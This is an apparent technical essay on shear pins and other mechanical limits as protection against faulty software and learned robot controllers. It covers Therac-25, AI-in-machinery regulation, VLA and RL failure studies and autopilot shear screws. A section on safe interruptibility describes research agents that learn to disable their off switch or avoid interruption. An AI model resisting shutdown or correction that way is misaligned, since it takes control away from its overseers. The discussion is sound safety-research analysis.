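Fixing the bug behind the Tyler deaths did not make the Therac-25 safe. In January 1987, a different error gave a patient in Yakima, Washington, an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. The program used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable, and it skipped the check when the counter was at zero. The counter could not go above 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero. The operator pressed "set" at one of those moments, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position.

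AECL eventually added a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, along with an independent position sensor and a hardware interlock for the turntable. A consultant had recommended such a position sensor in September 1985, before four of the six overdoses. Some hospitals had already added their own safeguards. A clinic in Vancouver installed an interlock to check the beam current, though AECL called it redundant.

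The Therac-25 case is strong evidence for protection that doesn't depend on the software it guards against. It is weaker evidence for shear pins, because the Therac-20's protective circuits used sensors and electrical power. Leveson and Turner also object to blaming the accidents on software alone, and AECL's conduct supports their objection. In February 1986 the company told the Yakima hospital that an overdose was impossible, although it had already investigated the one in Hamilton, Ontario.

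### Official guidance in late 2026

Governments have begun to address AI in machinery, mostly by asking for separate safeguards and human oversight. The broadest advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight agencies from seven countries, including the US. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps and production lines.

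In voluntary guidance, the agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They advise operators to set thresholds at which a plant reverts to non-AI control, to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, and to log the AI's decisions under a separate identity.

The guidance from CISA and its partners also allows every layer to be software. They recommend falling back on traditional automation or manual control, and traditional automation is often another program. They expect that, as operators gain experience, some software thresholds can be replaced by anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns instead of comparing a reading with a set number. That may catch subtler faults, but it lacks the fixed, easily tested limit that makes a shear pin attractive.

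The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, takes effect on 20 January 2027, so the older Machinery Directive still applies in December 2026. A summary from the European Parliament lists six higher-risk categories that an outside body must assess. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Another is removable mechanical transmission devices, which include tractor driveshafts. Both the shaft that drives the example mill and a neural network that detects hands in front of the blade could therefore need outside assessment.

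The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of rules for high-risk AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved most of them out of the Act. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers can show compliance through standards written for the AI Act. The French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements still apply, but no harmonised standards on AI exist under it yet.

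Ståhl and Romani (2026) call this a two-year limbo in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't apply the emergency brake, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

They also worry about any further narrowing of the definition of a safety component. The 2026 regulation defines it as a part meant to prevent or reduce risks, or one whose failure endangers people or property. A network that only optimises the mill's feed would not meet the first test, but it might meet the second, because a carriage that starts at the wrong moment can kill someone.

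The international standards body ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, published a technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, in 2024. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. The report describes ways to use AI in or alongside safety functions, including supervision by conventional systems, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. The two bodies then began work on a specification, TS 22440.

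Cyber-informed engineering, an approach promoted by the US Department of Energy and Idaho National Laboratory, comes closest to the shear pin. Engineers identify the worst physical result that a digital failure or an attack could cause, then try to prevent it by design, preferably with something that works whatever the computers do, such as a relief valve on a pressure vessel. In the mill, they would put shear bolts in the blade's driveline to protect the arbor, and a fixed barrier beside the carriage track to protect the sawyer.

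## Learned controllers behind a fixed mechanical limit

Whether the electric mill's bolts ever break depends on how its network goes wrong, and researchers have begun to measure how similar networks fail.

### Failures that raise the load

The closest evidence comes from vision-language-action (VLA) models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as picking up a tin of soup. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on these tasks, changing one feature at a time. The table shows how often three of the models succeeded.

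| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Layout of the objects | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |

OpenVLA-OFT's good score when the wording of instructions varies is misleading, because on one group of tasks it did about as well with no instruction at all. When Fei and colleagues asked for tomato sauce instead of soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models still tended to go for the soup.

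Newer models cope better with changes in lighting. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the best of six models averaged 85% across similar changes, but the six together averaged only 58% with a moved camera and 60% with a changed robot. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, and success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. The models kept on average 48% of their normal success rate when commands arrived late, compared with 70% when some commands never arrived.

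These tests measure whether the robot finished the task, not how hard it pushed, so sorting the failures by load takes some guesswork. A robot that reaches for the soup's old position closes its hand on air, and one that fetches the wrong tin lifts an ordinary weight. Neither mistake would trip a force limiter. A moved camera is more likely to trip one, because a robot that misjudges a height may drive its hand into the table. A delay is also more likely to, because it leaves the arm moving after it should have stopped. *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (2021) notes that collisions typically push a robot's joints past their torque limits.

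In the mill, poor light might lead the network to underestimate a log's width and keep feeding it until the saw jams, which would break the bolts. A network that ignored an order for thicker boards would cut the old size all day at normal torque without breaking the bolts.

One test on a real robot did measure force. The robot in Lee (2026), *How Force Enters Matters*, lowers a suction cup onto a stack of battery-cell cases, which tolerate at most 15 newtons. The stack is so stiff that about three millimetres of extra travel reaches that limit. Lee trained a VLA model on 100 demonstrations of the arm pressing, stopping and backing off. The model also received the force at the wrist. In every trial, the model was still commanding the arm to descend after contact when a separate safety layer stopped it, at 15.4 to 18.7 newtons.

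Lee then fed recorded contact forces to the model to see how its commands changed. A force of 8 newtons cancelled 36% of the downward command, but 12 newtons cancelled only 28%. The model had learned to respond to the forces in its demonstrations, but its response weakened at the higher force, where it was needed most. Lee changed how the force signal entered the network and trained it further on the same data. At 12 newtons, the new version's command reversed direction. On the real robot, a version built the same way stopped by itself in every pick, at a median of 2.5 newtons.

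A force sensor can make a large difference without such a change. In *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025), a controller without a force sensor failed to react to large contact forces 412 times, compared with 22 times for one that had it. Lee's result is still a good argument for a separate limit, because Lee's model had both the sensor and the right examples, and its error on held-out demonstrations was no worse than the improved version's.

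### Rapid switching and worn pins

Some controllers learn by trial and error through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and adjusts the controller's neural network to raise the score. If the score measures only performance on the task, a controller that jerks the motor back and forth can score as well as one that moves it steadily. Training in simulation doesn't reveal the wear this causes, because simulated motors don't wear out. The network can also turn slight sensor noise into large changes in its commands to the motor.

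*Athena-WBC* (2026) measured rapid oscillations in the commands that controllers send to humanoid robots. Without smoothing, oscillations at 8 to 25 cycles a second made up 6.3% of the command signal's energy, compared with 0.9% for an existing controller. In *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2023), a controller trained without a reward for smoothness made the real robot vibrate. Sambhus, Gokce and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Force Control*, trained a network directly on a motor that drives a weighted pendulum. They capped the current partly because an untrained network could switch high currents abruptly, and the resulting vibration could damage the machine.

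The best-known remedy is CAPS (conditioning for action policy smoothness), which Mysore and colleagues introduced in 2021. As *Motion-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Object Localization* (2026) describes it, CAPS penalises the difference between consecutive commands during training. A further term penalises different responses to nearly identical readings:

penalty = λ_t × |a_t − a_(t+1)| + λ_s × |π(s) − π(s′)|

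Here a_t and a_(t+1) are consecutive commands, π(s) is the command for a sensor reading s, and s′ is s with a little noise added. Each λ sets the strength of one term. In *Athena-WBC*, CAPS cut the rapid share from 0.063 to 0.011, and a newer variant, Grad-CAPS, cut it to 0.007.

Too much smoothing makes a controller sluggish. In *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), a robot succeeded 96.0% of the time with weak CAPS smoothing and 73.3% with strong CAPS smoothing. *ZAPS-DA* (2026) reports a newer method that reduced steering jitter in a driving simulator by a factor of 14.7, with slightly worse task performance. CAPS reduced jitter by a factor of 2.7 relative to its own baseline.

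*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) warns that such oscillation can greatly shorten the life of components. But no published test seems to have used a jittery controller to load a shear pin until it cracked, so the link to pin fatigue is an inference.

Suppose the mill's network makes the motor's torque rise and fall by 25% of full load, ten times a second. At the blade's shaft, the blade has an inertia of 16.4 kg·m² and the motor's rotor acts like 2.7. The swing in torque speeds up and slows down both of them, and the bolts between them carry the blade's share:

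16.4 / (16.4 + 2.7) ≈ 86%

The heavy blade therefore does little to shield the bolts, which carry a swing of about 113 newton-metres either way. If the average load is half of full load and the threads lie in the shear plane, the bolts break at 830 newton-metres and have an endurance limit of about 129. The Goodman sum is then

113/129 + 264/830 ≈ 1.2

The sum is above 1, so the bolts will eventually crack. At ten swings a second, they go through a million swings in 28 hours. A sawyer who loads the saw once a minute would take about eight years of working days to reach a million, although each of those swings would be larger. Smoothing that halved the network's swing would lower the sum to about 0.76.

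### When the limiter is there in training

No one seems to have published a trial of a learned controller behind a shear pin, a slip clutch or any other mechanical torque limiter. Some robots have related protections. *A Chain-Driven, Sandwich-Legged Quadruped Robot* (Singh, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-legged robot with steel end stops on its joints to protect the people testing it, but the stops limit position rather than torque. *TriFinger* (Wüthrich, Widmaier and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-fingered robot on which neural networks can train unattended for days. It relies for protection on software checks and a drive that gives way when something hits a finger.

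The most useful evidence comes from a one-legged hopping robot that Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained in simulation to do a front flip, as described in *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*. The robot landed one flip, but landing the second fractured the sun gear, the central gear in an ankle motor's gearbox. The gear acted as a shear pin, although it was an expensive part that was not meant to break.

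Kang and colleagues then penalised high gearbox loads in the simulation, and whenever the load passed a critical threshold they ended the attempt with a probability of 50%. Ending it every time would have discouraged the network from exploring early in training. The new controller learned to land on one corner of the foot and roll, which reduced the estimated peak torque at the motor from about 21 to 17 newton-metres. It completed eight flips without breaking anything. Two flips against eight is a small sample, but the change in landing technique makes luck an unlikely explanation.

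It makes sense to train a controller in simulation, where overloads don't break real pins. In *Fast Skill Learning for Variable Compliance Robotic Assembly* (2019), a robot learning to insert parts exceeded its force limit 816 times in 1,100 attempts. A shear pin set to that limit might have needed replacing hundreds of times. Even a resettable cut-out interrupts training. Sambhus and colleagues had an emergency stop on their pendulum, so they added a softer boundary inside the stop's limit that pushed the pendulum back towards the middle. The network could then train unattended overnight for 12 hours.

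A controller trained with a limit may operate right up to it. Kang and colleagues also simulated how a motor's available torque falls as it speeds up, and the network learned to run the motor close to that limit because a flip needs as much torque as the motor can supply.

That habit would damage bolts in a sawmill. The example mill's bolts break at about 1,210 newton-metres but start to bend at 900. A controller trained in a simulation that included only the breaking torque could learn to let jams peak at 1,100, since no simulated bolt would break. In the real mill, this would bend every bolt and break the weaker ones, some of which give way at about 970. An engineer could vary the simulated breaking torque from one attempt to the next, or set it at 800, so that the controller learned to leave a margin.

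Training a controller to use less force doesn't replace the shear pin. *PAC-ACT* (2026) added a penalty for excessive force and reduced a controller's median peak force from 105 to 21 newtons. The highest peak fell from 8,452 to 121 newtons, still just over twice the safety threshold of 60 newtons.

### Why avoiding a break is different from avoiding an off switch

AI safety researchers worry about machines that learn to avoid being switched off. The worry applies to any controller that keeps learning while people interrupt it. At first sight, a controller that learns to avoid breaking its shear pin is also learning to avoid being switched off.

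Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This lowers the expected reward for going out to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

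Whether a robot learns this depends on the training method. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next situation)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action actually taken next)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. If a person forces the robot to stop in the next situation, Sarsa's target includes the low value of stopping. Q-learning's target uses the value of the best available action, so the interruption doesn't affect it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that, as long as the robot still explores enough, a robot trained with Q-learning eventually behaves as though nobody will interrupt it again, and that one trained with Sarsa may not. A small change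 to Sarsa fixes this by basing the target on the action the controller would have chosen, whatever the person made it do.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) groups Sarsa with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the controller's behaviour directly. Kang and Sambhus both used a policy-gradient method, so interruptions matter for the kind of controller that now runs real robots.

A stop button replaces the controller's command, whereas a broken shear pin stops the blade while the motor still carries out the command. The stopped blade is part of the next state, and the unfinished board affects the reward. Q-learning and Sarsa should therefore both learn to avoid breaks, provided that the training data record each break as an event in the environment.

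In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested four learning methods in two small simulated worlds, and each method went wrong in one of them. In the first world, the robot could disable its off switch. The second contained a bottle of whisky, which gave a small reward but made most of the robot's later moves random. Q-learning and a modified Sarsa ignored changes to the robot's actions, whether the switch or the whisky caused them, so they left the switch alone and drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and a method based on simulated evolution allowed for both kinds of change, so they disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

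Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can get the right behaviour in both examples by treating the whisky as part of the environment and the off switch as an override. The same distinction would suit the mill. If the training program logs a broken bolt as an override, Q-learning may go on breaking bolts. Deleting every run that ends in a break is no better, because the controller is then never trained on the consequences of a break.

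The mill's owner wants the controller to avoid breaking shear pins because it usually does so by feeding the log more slowly, which also protects the arbor. A stop button is different because people use it to overrule a controller they believe is wrong, so a controller that learns to keep them from pressing it has escaped correction. Learning to avoid pin breaks can still go wrong if the controller has too much choice. For example, if it also selects the logs, it might protect the pins by never sawing oak.

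### When the limiter comes later

An owner is more likely to buy a trained network and fit the pin afterwards. An intact pin passes on the motor's torque almost unchanged, so the network should work as before. A slip clutch that limits torque during normal work is riskier. In Kang and colleagues' simulations, a network trained without the realistic torque limit completed the flip under its original conditions, but when they applied the limit, the robot turned too slowly and landed before completing the rotation. *RobustVLA* (2025) found that even slight errors in carrying out commands, such as those caused by a badly calibrated motor or a short delay, led to large failures in VLA models.

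In *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017), a robot starts with a low torque limit, which restricts the damage it can do under any controller. According to the paper, the controller may need to adapt each time the limit changes. Supplying the limit as an input can reduce the need for this. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) tested controllers at eleven force limits. The controller that received the limit changed how hard it tried to advance, while one trained without that input did not. With such a controller in the mill, someone who fitted a stronger bolt would also have to enter its rating.

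The break itself is the bigger problem. A network trained on recordings of good sawyers has had few or no examples of broken pins, and nothing in its training determines what it does after a pin breaks.

### When the controller doesn't know that the pin has gone

Many learned controllers choose a target position for each joint, and a simple program turns it into torque. Kang and colleagues use the standard rule:

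torque = K_p × (target − position) − K_d × speed

K_p and K_d are fixed numbers, and the torque grows with the distance from the target. With a K_p of 50 newton-metres per radian, a joint that is 0.1 radians off gets 5 newton-metres. Suppose a pin in the joint breaks and the arm sags to 0.8 radians from its target. If the position sensor is on the arm, the program commands 40 newton-metres and the motor races, but the arm doesn't respond. If the sensor is on the motor, the motor reaches its target, the measured error disappears, and the controller continues as if the arm had moved.

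The mill has the same problem. If the speed sensor is on the blade, the drive detects that the saw is slowing and adds torque. At its full-load torque of about 162 newton-metres, and with little to turn except its own rotor, the motor could gain another 1,760 revolutions a minute in about 0.3 seconds unless the drive capped its speed. If the sensor is on the motor, the speed looks normal and the load looks light. A network that had learned to feed logs faster when the wood is soft might then speed up the carriage and push the log into a blade that is coming to a stop.

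A controller that keeps learning after the pin breaks adds a further risk, because the break creates a mismatch similar to the one caused by a slipped position sensor. Sambhus and colleagues warn that when a sensor slips, the network learns the wrong behaviour from its readings and may damage the machine. They advise cutting the power, recalibrating the sensor and only then resuming training.

The remedy is to report what happened after each command. *TriFinger* records both the command that the network requested and the one that the software allowed, but a broken pin wouldn't appear there because the motor would still have carried out the command. In *CaPtain* (2026), the controller receives a "receipt" after every movement with the reason the arm stopped, the distance it moved and the peak force. If a pin had broken, the receipt would show no movement and almost no force.

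On the mill, a speed sensor on each side of the bolts would be enough to detect a break. While the bolts are intact, the motor turns 3.26 times for every turn of the blade. If that ratio changes and stays changed, the bolts have broken or the belts are slipping, and a short program can stop the carriage and the motor without any input from the network.

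## Nuisance trips and what people do about them

A speed sensor can show that the mill's bolts have broken, but not whether the break was necessary. Some breaks will be nuisance trips, because the load varies from day to day and the strength varies from one pair of bolts to the next. Stronger bolts would break less often during ordinary sawing, but more of them would hold in a jam that bends the arbor.

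### Where load and strength overlap

Suppose the highest torque at the bolts on an ordinary day averages 750 newton-metres, with a standard deviation of 100, so the peak falls between 650 and 850 on about two days in three. These peaks exceed the full-load torque of 527 because the engine's momentum adds to them. The bolts break at 1,210 newton-metres on average. If the usual ±20% spread in breaking torque covers two standard deviations, one standard deviation is 121.

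In Auburn University's *Interference Theory for Stress and Strength*, a part's reliability is the chance that its strength exceeds the load on it. If load and strength each follow a bell-shaped normal curve and don't affect each other, the difference between them also follows one, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of theirs. The chance that a day's peak breaks the bolts is then

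P = Φ((mean peak load − mean strength) / √(sum of the two variances))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. For the mill,

P = Φ((750 − 1,210) / √(100² + 121²)) = Φ(−2.93) ≈ 0.0017

or about 0.6 trips a year if the mill runs every day. If fatigue takes 20% off the mean strength, the chance rises to about 0.08 a day, or one trip in twelve days. Losing a fifth of their strength makes the bolts nearly 50 times as likely to break.

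Missed trips depend on how much torque the rest of the driveline can take. Suppose the arbor starts to bend at 1,500 newton-metres, and bolt strength always varies by the same percentage.

| Average breaking torque | Chance of a nuisance trip | Pairs of bolts that hold past 1,500 N·m |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 N·m | One in 26 days | Fewer than one in a million |
| 1,210 N·m | One in 590 days | One in 120 |
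| 1,400 N·m | One in 35 years | One in 4 |

The 35-year figure is only rough, because it depends on the far tail of the normal curve and a single frozen log could invalidate it. The direction of the trade-off is still reliable, and no choice of bolt improves both columns.

A more accurate limiter, at ±5%, could trip at 1,053 newton-metres and cause no more nuisance trips than the bolts, if ±5% also covers two standard deviations. That setting is only 13% lower, but the maximum torque before release falls by more. The strongest bolts might hold until about 1,450 newton-metres, whereas the limiter should let go by about 1,110. This assumes that the limiter achieves ±5%, which only one of the three couplings Vöth and Sippel tested did at every speed.

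Improving the limiter's accuracy beyond ±5% would gain the owner almost nothing. Even a perfect limiter would need a threshold of 1,043 to allow for variation in the load. Feeding the logs more evenly would help more. If that halved the spread of the daily peaks, the ±5% limiter could trip at about 910.

### One pair of bolts over many days

The same pair of bolts stays in the machine from day to day, and a pair that is strong one day is still strong the next. The figure of 0.6 trips a year would be right if the owner instead fitted a new, randomly chosen pair every morning.

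An average pair would break about once in 1,300 years under these loads, leaving fatigue aside. A pair two standard deviations weaker than average, at 968 newton-metres, would last about 68 days. The chance that a given pair breaks within n days is

P(n) = 1 − ∫ f(s) × G(s)ⁿ ds

where f(s) describes how common each strength s is, and G(s) is the chance that a day's peak stays below s. Over 365 days this comes to about 0.095. Ten identical mills would have about one trip between them in the first year, instead of the six that the simpler formula predicts.

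An owner whose bolts break in the first few weeks probably drew a weak pair, and the next pair is likely to be stronger unless the whole box is weak. Fatigue, by contrast, weakens the bolts a little each day, so a year without a break doesn't guarantee another.

### Dynon's shear screws

Pilots of light aircraft have described this problem in more detail than sawyers have. Dynon Avionics makes instruments and autopilots, many for home-built aircraft. Its autopilot moves the ailerons and elevator with servos, which connect to the same linkage as the pilot's stick. If the gears inside a servo jam, the stick jams too. The pilot can then free the controls by pushing hard enough to break a small screw in the servo.

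The shear screw is the last of several ways to stop the autopilot. According to Dynon Avionics, a pilot can press a button on the display or the disconnect switch, cut power to the servos, or overpower them by hand without harming them. None of these frees a servo whose gears have jammed. The company says it chose a screw over a clutch because clutch-driven servos are typically more complex, have many more moving parts and are more likely to fail mechanically. The person with the Belsaw M-14 similarly worried about clutches sticking.

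The screw joins the servo's arm to a disc on its shaft, and a nut holds the arm in place. Dynon Avionics' *Dynon Servo Shear Screw Replacement Instructions* limits the nut to 4.5 inch-pounds, which takes very little force on a spanner, because tightening it further changes the torque at which the screw breaks. Friction then carries part of the load, as it does with the mill's bolts, and a pilot trying to break free of the servo would have to overcome that friction as well as break the screw.

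In the Dynon forum thread *Servo Shear Screws*, William_Ince asked whether the company planned to make the screws stronger. Dynon replied that it had no firm plans, since a screw has to survive normal use but break when something goes wrong mechanically. But it added that "we're seeing more screws shearing than we'd expect" and said it was looking into the problem.

In the same thread, Doug1, an owner in Australia, then described two breaks. Some children had sat in the parked aircraft and waggled the stick hard for about half a minute. On the next flight the autopilot wandered about 6 degrees to either side of its course, though it had previously stayed within 1 or 2. Doug1 doubled the roll sensitivity setting, which helped. Then, in severe turbulence, the aircraft suddenly rolled too far and didn't recover, so Doug1 disconnected the autopilot and flew home. The roll servo's screw had broken.

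With a new screw, the autopilot held its course to within about a degree at the original setting. That screw broke after 35 hours without any real turbulence, even though Doug1 had left the nut finger-tight and cut the servo's maximum torque to about 60%. Doug1 suspected short, sharp loads. A gust that hits an aileron has to turn the servo's motor as well, so the screw between them takes the shock even with the autopilot off. As with the electric mill's rotor, limiting the motor's torque doesn't reduce this shock.

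Another owner, bpattonsoa, was flying from Nebraska to Oregon when the elevator servo's screw broke after two hours of rough air, and flew the elevator by hand for the remaining six hours. According to bpattonsoa, Dynon had recognised a fatigue problem and offered a better screw.

Dynon pointed out that thousands of its autopilots were in use and that most aircraft never broke a screw. Forum threads attract the owners who did. But enough people asked how to replace the screw that the company made an instructional video, which it announced in Dynon Avionics' *New Video* (2015). It also began what it called "a pretty deep engineering investigation", and later said in William_Ince's thread that a redesigned screw was shipping. Owners who had broken screws could request one, and other owners didn't need to replace theirs.

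In *Dynon autopilot shear screw*, seagull compared an old screw with its replacement and reported that the narrow neck under the head, where the screw breaks, had widened from 0.070 to 0.100 inches. Seagull dated the change to 2017. The new neck has about twice the cross-sectional area, so if both screws are the same metal, a pilot with a jammed servo has to apply about twice the force to break the new one.

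Dynon appears to have fixed its nuisance trips partly by raising the threshold, as a mechanic does by fitting a stronger bolt. But Dynon designed the servo and could work out how much spare force a pilot has.

The new screws can still break. *Another shear screw* describes how the roll servo in rocclobster's aircraft broke two screws in about 450 hours. The second was a newer screw meant to resist fatigue better, and it broke on a perfectly calm day during a practice instrument approach.

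None of these owners reported a jammed servo, so as far as they knew, every break was a nuisance trip. An owner in seagull's thread quotes Dynon's manual, which compares a broken screw to a blown fuse and tells owners to correct the underlying problem before replacing the screw. But Dynon's support staff told an owner in lwhitlow's thread, *Broke the shear pin. Dumb move!*, that screws sometimes fatigue after a lot of use and "maybe you just got unlucky". Both explanations are reasonable, but the broken screw looks much the same either way without a microscope, so an owner can't easily tell which one applies.

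### How pilots found a broken screw

A broken screw sets off no alarm, and several owners noticed it only when the aircraft flew strangely. In the forum thread *Dynon Skyview Autopilot Issues*, scrtsqrl's autopilot slowly rolled the aircraft left to around 70 degrees and kept turning past its set heading. The owner was fairly sure that a screw had broken but didn't want to remove the servo to check. Another forum member suggested the simpler test of engaging the servo on the ground and holding the stick still while someone pushes on an aileron. If the aileron moves, the screw has broken. Some resistance doesn't prove that the screw is intact, though, because the broken edges can still catch on each other.

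In *Sheared screw and auto-trim interaction*, a second automatic system hid the break. The owner had built a device that adjusts the aircraft's trim, the small correction that keeps it flying level without pressure on the stick. After the roll screw broke, this device kept steering the aircraft along most of its route. The trim indicator had behaved oddly for some time, but the owner had blamed a faulty spring. The fault became obvious only when the autopilot commanded a large turn and the aircraft didn't turn.

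That owner asked Dynon whether the servo could detect a broken screw. Dynon said there was no automatic test, but that a pilot could engage the autopilot on the ground and feel whether it held the controls with its usual strength. The owner added this test to the checks before take-off.

The repair is cheap but inconvenient. Seagull removed 69 screws to reach the servo and replace the one that had sheared. Each broken screw leaves a stub in one of the disc's three threaded holes, so an owner can fit two replacements before all three are blocked and Dynon wants the servo back. One owner in rocclobster's thread avoided returning it by drilling into the three stubs and removing them with a screw extractor from a car-parts shop.

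### The rules for overriding an autopilot

Aviation regulators have long required that a pilot be able to override an autopilot. The US rule for small aeroplanes in the Federal Aviation Administration's *§ 23.1329 Automatic pilot system* (2010), since rewritten, required either that the pilots could disengage the autopilot quickly and positively, or that one pilot could overpower it enough to control the aeroplane. Home-built aircraft don't have to meet these certification rules, but Dynon's servos allow both.

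Large helicopters must have both under *§ 29.1329 Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. For airliners, the eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* requires a quick disconnect on each pilot's control wheel, and the autopilot must not create a hazard when the crew pushes against it. It also requires a distinct visible and audible warning whenever the autopilot disengages. A shear screw that breaks silently would need a sensor to meet the warning requirement.

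None of these rules specifies a shear screw, and a disconnect can also fail to work. *Automatic Pilot Servos, Servo-Disconnects and Overpower Forces* (2011), a bulletin from Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, warns that servos sometimes deteriorate until their safety mechanisms no longer work, often from lack of lubrication. It adds that servos that look alike can need very different forces to overpower them, so a mechanic who fits the wrong one may change the threshold by accident. *Autopilots and Trim Runaways in General Aviation Aircraft* (2026), which Britain's Civil Aviation Authority published after recent accidents and incidents with autopilots and electric trim, tells pilots to test the disconnect before flight and says this may include the servos' override clutches. It also lists turbulence among the common reasons autopilots disconnect by themselves.

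### Stronger bolts

No regulator controls which shear bolts a sawmill owner uses, and the hardware shop sells stronger ones. A grade 5 bolt has a minimum tensile strength of 120,000 pounds per square inch, compared with 74,000 for grade 2, and looks much the same except for three lines on its head. Fitting one raises the torque at which the mill's shear bolt breaks by 62%, from 1,210 to about 1,960 newton-metres. A grade 8 bolt, at 150,000 pounds per square inch, roughly doubles it to 2,450.

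With grade 5 bolts, the chance of a nuisance trip falls to about two in 100 million per day, so the breaks stop and the repair seems to have worked. But if the arbor bends at 1,500 newton-metres, about 99% of grade 5 pairs are too strong to protect it. Even after losing a fifth of its strength to fatigue, an average pair would hold up to about 1,570 newton-metres.

Machine Design says that people commonly replace a weakened pin with a much stronger one, and that this leaves no protection. That is slightly overstated, because an arbor that could withstand 2,500 newton-metres would still have some protection, but in most mills nobody knows how much torque the arbor can withstand.

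The mechanic's mistake is understandable. Each nuisance trip means a stopped saw, a half-cut log and a walk to the toolbox. A bolt that is too strong causes no trouble until the saw hangs, which may be years later, when someone else may own the mill. Contributor G's advice to move up a grade after repeated breaks makes this worse when the cause is fatigue. New bolts of the same grade would reduce the daily chance from 0.08 to 0.0017, and replacing them on a schedule could keep it there.

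Aircraft owners do the same thing. TruTrak, another autopilot maker, found that some of its servo screws lacked the adhesive that keeps them from working loose. While it prepared a replacement, one owner in TrutrakTech's thread *Trutrak Servo Screws Update!* fitted a steel screw, replaced the nylon washer with a toothed lock washer and glued the assembly together. As evidence that the repair worked, the owner reported nearly stripping the screw while trying to remove it. Another member pointed out that the arm has to be able to turn once the screw breaks, or a jammed servo would lock the controls. TruTrak's representative agreed that a lock washer would defeat the screw's purpose. The owner had fixed the loose screw but had probably disabled the cut-out.

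A learned controller could lead a mill owner to make the same mistake. Suppose a new network feeds the logs less evenly than the sawyer did, and the daily peak torque rises from 750 ± 100 to 850 ± 150 newton-metres. The daily chance of a trip would rise from 0.0017 to about 0.03, or roughly one trip a month. The owner would see the bolts breaking more often and might well conclude that they are too weak. Grade 5 bolts would stop the breaks but also remove the only sign that the network was overworking the machine. The Therac-20's blown fuses were easy to dismiss in the same way.

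### How often people defeat safeguards

Nobody seems to have counted how many shear pins are the wrong grade. The nearest evidence concerns guards and interlocks in German factories. In 2003 the HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, helped start a study of why workers disable safety devices. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) used two questionnaires in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*.

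In the first, 940 people estimated what share of the protective devices at the companies they knew was permanently or temporarily out of action. About 65% of the respondents were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were other people attending training courses. The overall estimate was just under 37%. The companies' own safety specialists gave a lower estimate, just under a third.

Inspectors visiting metalworking companies filled in the second questionnaire whenever they found a defeated device or an employee told them about one. This gave details of 202 machines. According to the full report, which the HVBG's successor DGUV publishes, 58% of them dated from 1995 or later, so old machinery wasn't the main explanation. Defeating the device took about 12 minutes on average.

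People most often disabled devices to save time. In the first questionnaire, 43% of the reasons that people volunteered were about working faster, producing more or coping with time pressure. On the machines that inspectors examined, operators also wanted a better view of the work. For roughly 30% to 40% of the machines that people had altered for automatic running or for setting up, there was no safe way to do the job with the device working. When people had disabled a device for a particular task, they left it disabled for automatic running in 69% of cases. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown the customer how to disable the device.

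Operators rated the resulting danger at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 6, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. The report attributes the gap to operators' daily experience of working at such a machine, where usually nothing happens. An owner with grade 5 bolts would likewise see nothing go wrong until the saw jammed.

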